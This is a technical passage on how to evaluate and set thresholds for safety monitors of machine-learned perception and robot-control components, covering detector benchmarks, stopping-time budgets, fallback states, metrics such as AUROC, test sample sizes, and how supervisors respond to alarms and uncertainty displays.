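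Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this probe with other detectors on 600 simulated attempts at six tasks. Half of the attempts failed. The AUROC figures are for whole attempts, and the unseen tasks were left out of the detector's training.

| Detector | Main signal | Needs failed attempts for training | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | Time per check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
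| SAFE (simpler version) | Failure classifier on internal features | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.12 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Progress judged by a separate vision-language model | Yes | 0.922 | Not tested | 550 |
| Progress probe | Progress read from internal features | No | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.026 |
| FAIL-Detect (feature version) | Unfamiliar internal features | No | 0.904 | 0.634 | 0.17 |
| FIPER, image part | Unfamiliar pictures | No | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.25 |
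| FIPER, action part | Entropy of action chunks | No | 0.793 | 0.843 | 1.1 |
| Sentinel's consistency check | Agreement between successive chunks | No | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.40 |

The detectors that measure unfamiliarity lost most of their advantage on unseen tasks, presumably because everything about a new task is unfamiliar. The table is somewhat unfair to FIPER and Sentinel, whose parts are meant to work together.

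The whole-attempt scores may also overstate how well the progress probe detects failures. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) found that on one set of simulated tasks, a plain timer would have flagged every failure and only 10 percent of successes, because every failed attempt ran to the time limit. The progress score also rises with elapsed time whenever the predicted fraction does not change, and Bhardwaj and colleagues did not compare the probe with a timer.

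The alarms also came late. With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the progress probe caught 64 percent of failures by the end of the attempt, and its alarms came, on average, 60 percent of the way through. That may be early enough to call a supervisor about a badly stacked block, but a detector like this cannot replace a bumper or a range sensor.

Jadhav and colleagues studied how a detector performs after installation. They replayed 434 recorded attempts by real robot arms under four vision-language-action models, and switched to a new task or model version without giving the detector any signal of the change. A fixed detector's AUROC fell from 0.62 on its original task to 0.536, little better than guessing. Their detector refits its last layer after each attempt, using only whether the attempt succeeded. It reached 0.656, which is an improvement but still weak.

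Their threshold also moves, but only after successful attempts, because only those can produce false alarms. With a target of 10 percent false alarms, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore offsets nine such successes, which keeps the long-run rate near one in ten. The rule controls only the false-alarm rate, so if failures come to look more like successes, the monitor will miss more of them while false alarms stay on target. RAIN's white paper advises against systems that continue to learn in use unless this is absolutely necessary, so a nuclear site would probably do better to collect the outcomes and update the monitor at planned intervals.

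### From signal to response

Whatever the signal, the designer has five decisions to make.

1. **Signal.** Choose it for the failure the site fears most, such as the range sensor for reflections on a wet floor.
2. **Threshold rule.** The simplest rule, which *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses, raises an alarm when the score over a recent window exceeds a limit calibrated on successful runs. A filter can prevent a single bad picture from stopping the machine. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. With a camera that takes six pictures a second, this takes up to half a second.
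3. **Response.** Slow down, take another picture, stop, retreat or hand over to a simpler controller.
4. **Deadline.** Work out the latest moment at which the response still prevents harm.
5. **Confirmation.** Decide who or what must agree before the response starts, and before normal work resumes.

Steps 4 and 5 can conflict because confirmation takes time, even when software does it. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a threshold to flag anomalies and then a vision-language model to discard the harmless ones. This could spare supervisors many requests, but if the robot keeps moving while the model runs, the check uses up some of the time before the deadline.

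### A time budget for stopping

A machine travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before it brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, covers a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the inspection robot moves at 1 metre per second, uses the half-second filter and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, compared with 6 for the robotaxi in the table. It covers 0.5 metres during the filter and 0.5 metres while braking, so it stops in 1 metre. If it also asks a supervisor for permission to stop and keeps moving while it waits, even a reply in 8 seconds, rather than the usual minute, adds 8 metres to that distance.

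| | Inspection robot | Robotaxi at 50 kilometres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the filter | 0.5 m | 6.9 m |
| Braking distance | 0.5 m | 16.1 m |
| **Total if it stops first** | **1 m** | **23 m** |
| Extra distance while waiting 8 seconds | 8 m | 111 m |
| **Total if it asks first** | **9 m** | **134 m** |

The robot must therefore stop before it asks, and the supervisor's answer then has no deadline.

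The deadline depends on how far away the sensor is certain to detect an obstacle. In the lidar example, that distance is 2.5 metres for an obstacle 10 centimetres high. The robot needs the last 0.5 metres for braking, so it has 2 seconds to decide, and the filter uses half a second of that. For an obstacle 7 centimetres high, the distance is only 1 metre, which leaves no margin after braking and filtering. The site's operators would then have to lower the speed, shorten the filter or rely on the bumper.

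*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns against using average delays to set a time budget. If the software usually responds in 50 milliseconds but occasionally takes 600, the budget has to allow for 600. The survey also recommends keeping braking and collision protection on the machine so that they still work when the network connection fails.

### Shared blind spots and old data

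A monitor is least useful when it fails for the same reason as the component it watches. In tests on a real robot arm, the progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguished normal from failed moments with an AUROC of 0.92 when the arm moved a bag of candy, but only 0.26, much worse than guessing, when it poured coffee beans. The researchers suspect that spilled beans take up so little of the image that the policy's internal values hardly change, which would leave a monitor that reads those values with nothing to detect. But the probe scored 0.84 on the coffee task when that task was left out of its training, so figures from 20 attempts per task need some caution.

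Separate sensors can still fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, calibration, processors, power supplies and training data among the things they may share. A range sensor on the inspection robot would detect a fallen pipe in the dark, but it and the camera might both overlook a missing floor grating, because neither would detect anything in the way.

Old data can get past almost every monitor at once. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture of an empty corridor, the picture resembles the training data, the network's confidence is high and the output is plausible. After 2 seconds, the robot has moved 2 metres without a new picture. To prevent this, each measurement should carry a time stamp, and the system should reject any that is too old. The camera should apply the stamp when it takes the picture, because a stamp applied by the receiving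 computer would make an old picture look new. The robot also moves during permitted delays, so the governor's limit of 1.2 metres includes 0.2 metres for data that is 0.2 seconds old, along with 1 metre for filtering and braking.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping at once may suit an arm bolted to the floor, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that it can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. In its white paper, RAIN asks designers to define a fallback task or failsafe state for each task in case it fails partway through. The last two rows of the table and the responses in every row are illustrative.

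| Where the alarm finds the machine | Danger of stopping at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing on two legs | It falls over | Crouch or take hold of a support, then stop |
| Carrying a person | The person is thrown forward | Slow down gently |
| Holding a hot load | The load stays where it can burn someone | Put the load down in a place chosen beforehand |
| In the doorway of an escape route | It blocks people's way out | Back up along the path it has just travelled |
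| On a level crossing | A train may hit it | Drive clear of the rails, then stop |

The level crossing is the hardest of these cases because the safe response is to keep driving, possibly with the component the monitor has just flagged. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the vehicle reaches the rails. The vehicle should enter only if the monitor has raised no flag and there is room to stop on the far side. On the crossing, a simple controller could keep the vehicle on the path it checked before entering, using wheel sensors instead of the camera. Without such a controller, the designers cannot claim a safe state on the crossing, and the operating domain should exclude level crossings.

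## Testing the monitor and setting its threshold

A monitor that responds in time still has to respond to the right outputs. To check this, testers run the learned component and the monitor together on inputs with known answers and count four outcomes. For the ten inspection robots, the percentages assumed at the outset give these counts for one shift:

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor accepts it | Total |
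|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "path clear" verdict | 90 true alarms | 10 missed failures | 100 |
| Right "path clear" verdict | 495 false alarms | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | **585 requests** | **9,415** | **10,000** |

Recall is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, here 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags, here 5 percent. At these rates, only 90 of the 585 requests, about 15 percent, concern a real obstacle. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so flagging even 5 percent of them produces the other 495 requests.

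The monitor still reduces wrong verdicts from one in 100 of those the robots act on to about one in 940. But with a better network, a smaller share of the monitor's requests would be real. If only 10 of the 10,000 verdicts were wrong and the monitor stayed the same, the supervisor would get about 509 requests, of which 9 would be real. The number of requests matters as much as recall, because someone has to answer them all and people pay less attention to alarms that are usually false.

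### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and the false-alarm rate leave out how often the component is wrong, so they do not show how much safety a monitor adds. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that do. Testers score what follows each output twice, once for safety and once for progress with the task, and compare averages:

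safety gain = mean of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

residual hazard = mean of (safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor)

availability cost = mean of (progress without the monitor − progress with it)

In the simplest scoring, safety is 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong output and 1 otherwise, and progress is 0 if it rejects a right output and 1 otherwise. The three measures are then the true alarms, missed failures and false alarms, each divided by the number of outputs. For the robots they are 0.009, 0.001 and 0.0495. The first two add up to the component's own error rate, so

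recall = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

false-alarm rate = availability cost / (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

This scoring treats all errors as equally harmful, so a detector loses as much for overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement as for overlooking one in front of the car. The general definitions also let testers score the behaviour of the whole machine, which can look much worse.

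Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulated drives in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun glare or some other disturbance degraded the camera images. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors on individual images and reduced availability by 0.065. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the collisions, lowering the share of drives that ended in one from 15 percent to 7.5 percent, and availability fell by 80 percent. Much of that loss occurred because a simulated car that braked stayed stopped for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm removed all availability after it. A real car could drive on, but an inspection robot that has to wait for a supervisor is closer to the simulation.

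False alarms can also reduce safety. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone from an aerial image, and the monitor rejected zones that looked unsafe. The safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195 when each zone was judged separately, but 0.108 and 0.212 when the results were judged by where the drone would finally land. If the monitor rejects a good zone, the drone may have only worse ones left, or none. If it has none, it cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

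### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many researchers instead test how well monitors distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones. They mix ordinary test images with images from other sources and measure how well the monitor separates the two. The score does not depend on whether the component was right about any of the images.

Guérin and colleagues argued that this is the wrong test for a safety device. The line between usual and unusual inputs is arbitrary, and their brightened pictures showed that an unusual input need not lead to a wrong output.

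To find out how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs. They used the labels to reject every out-of-distribution image and accept every ordinary one, then counted the network's errors on the accepted images. Their 27 test sets paired each of three ordinary image collections with nine kinds of unusual input: three sets of unknown objects, three image changes (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks, which are small changes meant to fool a network. They ran two networks on each test set.

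The perfect detector should do best on the sets with unknown objects, because the network can never be right about those. Even there, it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, and it did worse on the other two kinds. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were tested on detecting wrong outputs or unusual inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for wrong outputs, but not for unusual inputs. A site that chose its monitor by the usual test, which measures detection of unusual inputs, might choose badly.

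Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the network gets wrong. The same study found that leaving those out, which is easy to do, raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of its alarms that were real stayed at 68 percent.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common methods cannot reliably recognise unusual inputs, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance measure distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing, because the network had no reason to learn how a dog differs from a cat.

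Confidence scores can be high for unusual objects and low for ordinary ones. For example, a photograph of two known objects gets low confidence because two labels fit. Across 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60 percent of unusual images on average. Larger networks reduced this error only slowly. Measures of uncertainty from limited training data became less useful for detecting unusual images as the ordinary training data grew, because that uncertainty fell for all inputs.

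There is a reasonable case for watching for unusual inputs and rejecting them as a precaution. A labelled test contains only the failures somebody thought to include, so the site has no evidence about whether the component will fail on an input unlike any of them. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because, they argue, such images are rare in practice.

The two positions are compatible if the monitor uses unfamiliarity as one of its signals but is scored on how many wrong outputs it stops. Under this scoring, flagging yellow plastic sheeting counts as a success only when the network misreads the sheeting. The site may still decide to accept the false alarms until it has tested the network on sheeting.

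### Benchmark results

In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) compared three monitors on 79 datasets of unknown objects, noise, sensor faults, changed conditions and adversarial attacks. One monitor examined the classifier's input, one its internal values and one its output. The researchers scored each monitor with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for always being right, 0 for guessing and −1 for always being wrong. Many scores were close to 0, and they concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. On ordinary German traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor attached.

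This result is now mostly of historical interest. The classifier was tiny by present standards, and the main scores measured how well the monitors spotted unusual inputs. The researchers also had to assume a threshold for the output monitor, which flagged 99 percent of the ordinary images in one test, so the thresholds may explain some of the failure. Some results were better, such as the input monitor's score of 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow.

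The April 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues scored its three monitors against the network's errors. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data, and the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False-alarm rate |
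|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The combination stopped 48 percent of the errors, and its gain was not far below the sum of the separate gains, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. But it rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have stopped 41 percent of the errors, so the combination did only modestly better than chance. The monitor of internal values did much better relative to chance. This comparison somewhat understates the domain monitor's performance, because that monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approach cone even if the network's output is correct. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical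 use.

They also corrupted the test images in 15 ways. Under light noise, the input monitor stopped every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 percent of the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The monitor of internal values flagged 6 percent of the wrong outputs and 46 percent of the right ones, which is worse than chance, probably because the noise disturbed the values it reads.

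Missed objects are especially hard to catch because the detector gives no confidence score for an object it didn't detect. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a lidar detector that reads its internal values over several successive frames. They tested it on 6,019 frames of recorded driving, in 15 percent of which the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. To catch half of those frames, the monitor had to flag 24 percent of the other frames as well. To catch 90 percent, it had to flag 64 percent of the others, and to catch 95 percent, it had to flag 76 percent. If set to catch 90 percent, a monitor like this would send the robots' supervisor more than 6,400 requests a shift. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects and so have a higher top score. Yatbaz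 and colleagues recommend their monitor only as a supplement to other evidence.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, got much better results by training on failures. They took about 64,000 photographs of people, labelled each by whether a detector had found everyone in it, and trained a monitor on most of them. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from a second, general-purpose vision network. Its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.525 to 0.543 for three methods designed to detect unusual inputs. With the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the detector had found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 percent in all images. A monitor trained on the same labels but using only the second network's description reached 69.1 percent, so most of the gain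 seems to come from combining the two networks.

The advantage shrank when the pictures changed. With the same threshold, the share of people found rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent in bad weather, and from 29.1 to 34.2 percent on average over six unfamiliar kinds of picture, including cartoons and sketches. The paper's conclusion also gives 85 percent for unfamiliar pictures, which does not match its results. An inspection site could copy the approach because its cameras and corridors change less than these pictures did, but it would first have to collect thousands of labelled pictures.

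### Why AUROC can favour the wrong monitor

AUROC, the chance that a random failure looks more suspicious than a random success, is also the monitor's average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. No site would operate at most of those rates. Suppose the plant can choose between two invented monitors:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Recall at a 1 percent false-alarm rate | 60% | 10% |
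| Recall at a 20 percent false-alarm rate | 68% | 90% |

If the supervisor can cope with only about 100 false alarms a shift, which is 1 percent of the correct verdicts, monitor A stops 60 of the 100 wrong verdicts and monitor B stops 10, even though monitor B has the higher AUROC. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, and rates above 20 percent, which are irrelevant to this site, make up four fifths of that range.

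In lidar tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, versions of the monitor that used four and eight frames had almost the same AUROC, 0.692 and 0.697, but their false-alarm rates at 95 percent recall were 83 and 77 percent. Adding one group of internal values to another version raised AUROC slightly, from 0.661 to 0.667, and also slightly raised the false-alarm rate at that recall. These differences are small, but they show that AUROC can improve on real data while the false-alarm rate gets worse.

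AUROC also does not depend on how rare failures are. If the scores of right and wrong verdicts follow two bell curves of equal width, the robots' monitor, with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, has an AUROC of 0.98. That is higher than Zimmermann and colleagues' 0.929, but 85 percent of the monitor's alarms are false. A buyer should therefore ask for recall at a false-alarm rate the site can handle, and use the component's own error rate to calculate the number of requests.

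### Moving the threshold

With the same bell curves, other thresholds would give the robots these results:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Missed failures | Requests | Share of requests that are real | Extra false alarms per extra failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 27 | 172 | 42% | – |
| 2% | 198 | 19 | 279 | 29% | 12 |
| 5% | 495 | 10 | 585 | 15% | 33 |
| 10% | 990 | 5 | 1,085 | 9% | 99 |
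| 20% | 1,980 | 2 | 2,078 | 5% | 330 |

Each step down the table requires a higher confidence before the robot may drive on. The first steps add few false alarms for each extra failure caught, and the last steps add many. The site should keep moving down the table while the figure in the last column is below the cost of a missed failure divided by the cost of a false alarm. Of these five settings, 5 percent is the best if a missed failure costs between 33 and 99 times as much as a false alarm. At a ratio of 50, for example, the total cost is 10 × 50 + 495 = 995 times that of one false alarm, compared with 1,148 at the 2 percent setting and 1,240 at the 10 percent setting.

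If the confidence measure is well calibrated, the threshold follows directly from the two costs. Accepting a verdict with confidence *c* has an expected cost of (1 − *c*) × *M*, where *M* is the cost of a missed failure. Flagging it has an expected cost of *c* × *F*, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

*c* < *M* / (*M* + *F*)

With a ratio of 50, the monitor should flag every verdict with a confidence below 50/51, or about 0.98. An overconfident network would let too many failures past this threshold, so the site still has to check the result by counting.

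The consequences of an error depend on the rest of the machine. The inspection robot has a bumper, and a missed failure usually ends in light contact, so a ratio of 50 may be defensible. Few people would accept any such ratio for a robotaxi that fails to see a pedestrian. The alternative is to set a limit on missed failures and accept the false alarms that follow. A limit of five missed failures per shift would require the 10 percent setting and 1,085 requests. If the site cannot answer that many, it needs a better network, a better monitor or fewer robots, because a lower threshold would break the limit.

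### Choosing the threshold without knowing the threat

Engineers find a threshold by trying many values on labelled examples, but they may have no examples of the failures that matter most. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this lack of examples worsens the choice of threshold. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats each, which were again unknown objects, image changes and adversarial attacks. For each monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold separately on four sets of examples: ordinary images alone, and ordinary images combined with the threat to be tested, with the other eight threats, or with all nine. They then tested each threshold on new images of that threat mixed with ordinary ones.

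Thresholds worked best when tuned on ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would later face. Adding other threats made the thresholds worse, because the scores became too spread out for any single threshold to suit them. Without examples of the threat to come, ordinary images alone were the better choice, provided the engineer used a suitable formula to pick the threshold. For the inspection site, this means photographing hazards that staff can foresee, such as failed lamps and wet floors, rather than downloading miscellaneous bad images. Staff can expect the monitor to perform worse than its test figures on hazards they did not foresee.

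The formula matters more than it may seem. Dang and colleagues first used F1, a common score that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold with the best F1 rejected every input in the test. This can happen when most outputs are wrong. If 80 of 100 are wrong, a monitor that rejects all 100 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The study's alternative to F1, the g-mean, is the square root of recall × (1 − false-alarm rate), which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

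Neither F1 nor the g-mean accounts for how serious a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. Among the five settings in the robots' table, F1 is highest at the 1 percent setting, which misses 27 failures. The g-mean is the same at the 5 and 10 percent settings, although one produces twice as many false alarms. A site that can estimate how serious each kind of error is, even roughly, should use those estimates to set the threshold instead.

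### How many failures a test needs

A monitor's measured recall depends only on the failures in the test, not on the number of correct outputs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports one of the most favourable results for a monitor of a perception system. The monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures (93.5 percent), with no false alarms in normal runs. In one case, it detected that a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from the system's output without leaving the area. But with only 31 failures, the true recall could plausibly be between 79 and 99 percent.

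The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of failures. For a monitor with a measured recall of 90 percent, the approximate 95 percent margins are:

| Failures in the test | Margin of error on recall | Verdicts needed if 1 percent are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | ±10 percentage points | 3,500 |
| 140 | ±5 percentage points | 14,000 |
| 860 | ±2 percentage points | 86,000 |
| 3,500 | ±1 percentage point | 350,000 |

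If the site only needs to claim that recall is above 90 percent, the earlier calculation for failure-free tests applies, with missed failures in place of wrong outputs. For 95 percent confidence, the monitor has to catch 29 of 29 failures, 45 of 46, or 59 of 61. Catching 29 of 31 does not support the claim. The test must use failures that were not used to tune the threshold, because a tuned threshold will perform better on those cases than on new ones.

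As in testing the network, 30 pictures of the same fallen pipe count as little more than one failure. Recall also depends on the mix of failures. If 90 of the robots' 100 wrong verdicts come from dim corridors and 10 from reflections on wet floors, a monitor that catches all of the first kind and none of the second has a recall of 90 percent. Testers should collect enough failures of each kind of concern at the site and report recall separately for each.

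Records from normal operation can add to the count, but a supervisor sees only the verdicts that the monitor flags. A site that relied on supervisors' answers would count 90 failures, all of them flagged, and might conclude that recall was 100 percent. The other ten failures are among the 9,415 accepted verdicts. At a minute per picture, a person checking accepted verdicts at random would need almost 16 hours, on average, to find one. Most of them lead to a bumper contact sooner than that, so the site should log every contact with the verdict and confidence that preceded it.

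## Telling the supervisor what the machine is unsure of

In one shift, the ten robots' monitor sends 585 requests, 90 of which concern a real obstacle. Those 90 are mixed in with hundreds of harmless pictures that look much the same, so the outcome depends on how closely the supervisor looks and how much they trust the machine. Showing the network's confidence beside each picture might help. In experiments, this kind of information has helped drivers more than people who only judge advice, and the supervisor's job is closer to judging advice.

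### Attention and trust

People look less often at a machine that rarely fails. This is partly because they lose vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal, and partly because they have other work to do, which is a sensible reason but still leads to missed failures. Suppose a supervisor glances at a robot's video for 6 seconds in every minute, and a failure stays visible for 10 seconds. The probability that the glance and the failure overlap is (6 + 10)/60, or about 27 percent. Even a supervisor who is fully alert at every glance would miss the other 73 percent of failures.

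Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish two errors people make when automation first fails after a long run of correct operation. They call it automation bias when the person follows wrong advice, and complacency when the person has stopped checking and doesn't notice that advice is missing. A supervisor who releases a robot towards a pipe because the screen wrongly reads "path clear" shows automation bias. Complacency would matter for the ten wrong verdicts the monitor misses only if the site expected someone to watch unflagged pictures.

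Experts can also rely too much on automation. When Friedman and colleagues tested a computerised diagnostic system, clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the system's wrong one in 6 percent of cases. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) uses the older terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for neglecting it. It links inappropriate use to accidents including the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty and a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California.

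Both errors are failures of trust to match what the machine can do. Lee and See proposed in 2004 that appropriate trust has three properties:

- calibration, meaning that trust agrees with the machine's real capability
- resolution, meaning that trust rises and falls as the capability does
- specificity, meaning that a person trusts each part of the machine separately.

A supervisor who trusts the robots equally on wet and dry floors may be well calibrated on average, but that trust has no resolution, meaning it doesn't vary with how reliable the robots are in each condition. ONR asks its inspectors to pay particular attention to systems like these robots, which deserve high trust in some conditions and little in others.

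Experience alone may not correct trust. In a driving-simulator experiment with four groups, a situation that the automation handled badly near the start of the drive had a lasting negative effect on trust. One early failure is weak evidence of average reliability, but a failure in a supervisor's first week with the robots could still lower their trust over the next year.

### When an aid is worse than none

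In 2007, Wickens and Dixon published an influential estimate of how reliable an aid has to be to help. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, and plotted the scores against reliability, the share of cases in which the aid was right. The fitted line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77). Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

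People often keep relying on a bad aid, although they could in principle ignore it and do no worse than before. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75 percent, even when they would do better without it.

The estimate is less certain than its fame suggests. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They measured each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Their line crossed zero at 65 percent, with a confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group with similar flight tasks, and without those studies the line would not have crossed zero.

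One of the two used an aid that was right 60 percent of the time. When all its errors were false alarms, it made students worse at their other flight tasks by 2.2 and 2.4 standard deviations. When all its errors were misses, the effects were −1.0 and +0.4. This suggests that the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors, at least when people have other work to do.

A site that wants to apply the 70 percent rule also has to decide which cases to count. The robots' monitor is right in 9,495 of 10,000 verdicts, so its reliability is 95 percent, far above the threshold. But 9,405 of those are correct acceptances, which no supervisor saw. Without them, it is right in 90 of 595 cases, or 15 percent. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting paths. Its reliability was above their interval when they counted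 a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval when they counted none.

Only 15 percent of the alarms the supervisor sees are true. The meta-analysis doesn't show how that would affect the aid's benefit. Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between the share of alarms that were true and the benefit of the aid, and the lowest share in their data was 23 percent. At that share, in a visual search task with no other work to do, the aid helped considerably (*d* of 1.0 and 1.8).

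### Crying wolf at 15 percent

When most alarms are false, people tend to answer them later, less often or with less care, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Schuler combined earlier experiments and found that when a larger share of alarms were true, people more often complied without checking (a regression coefficient of 0.74) and less often checked the alarms against other information (−0.52). A low share of true alarms therefore need not be harmful if people have other information to check and time to check it.

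The supervisor would not have enough time, because 585 one-minute requests do not fit into a 480-minute shift. Participants in Schuler's own experiments were under similar pressure. They searched images for threats while keeping a moving target centred, and they accepted some loss of accuracy in the search to give more attention to tracking the target.

A stopped robot waits until somebody answers, so the supervisor cannot ignore it. The cry-wolf effect would instead lead the supervisor to press "release" without checking properly. This habit is hard to unlearn because releasing the robot is correct 85 percent of the time. If the supervisor released one flagged robot in five this way, 18 real obstacles a shift would get past, nearly twice as many as the monitor misses.

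In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, an automated car sometimes drifted out of its lane, and drivers received notices that its confidence had fallen. Fewer drivers responded late when the notices perfectly matched the need to take over. When the match was poor and the drift had no visible reason, drivers were least likely to take over in advance, and some responded later.

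### Uncertainty displays in cars

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested drivers in a simulator who had other tasks to do while the car drove itself. Some of them saw a symbol, a schematic uncertain face, in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision, the time left before impact if nothing changes. They also understood the situation better and trusted the system more. In the same year, Helldin and colleagues tested seven bars in the instrument cluster, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster.

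A later experiment at Loughborough University measured the drawbacks as well. Thirty-four people sat in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour while they searched for shapes on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 91. Half of the participants saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. After 20 minutes, the car signalled the driver to take over, 7 seconds before it would have hit a stationary vehicle.

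| Average | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the request to the driver's first action | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time was not statistically significant, so the display seems to have improved the manoeuvre more than the speed of response. The improvement probably came from changes in the minute before the request. As the fog thickened, drivers who saw the heartbeat trusted the car less and moved their attention from the tablet to the road. The other drivers could see the same fog but changed neither their trust nor their attention.

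However, the heartbeat group reported more effort, finished fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and spent 12 percent of the time before the request looking at the display instead of the road. Several disliked having to keep checking it. A follow-up experiment that showed uncertainty separately for each function of the car found that less experienced drivers benefited most, and that the extra workload limited the benefit.

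Conveying confidence through sound or vibration might remove the need to look at a display. In a virtual-reality simulator study with 34 participants, either form improved trust and perceived safety, and participants spent less time on their other task.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion, but with weaker measures. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) gave 60 people in an online simulation a warning of uncertainty before the take-over request. Participants rated the warned scenarios better for notice and preparedness, but had only slightly less difficulty switching from a distracting task. Jansen, Colley and Rädler (2025) showed 50 people driving videos over three days, with the car's detections and their uncertainty drawn into the scene. Trust and perceived safety rose over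 time, but higher trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the car too little. More usefully, *With a Little Help From My Car* (*Human Factors*, February 2026) found that sharing what the car perceived made drivers less likely to switch off the automation themselves, without slowing their response to take-over requests.

Showing confidence to a supervisor helps only if the confidence is accurate. If the network is overconfident, a well-designed display would mislead people more effectively than a poor one. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts found that the 20 drivers they tested made more correct take-over decisions when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability.

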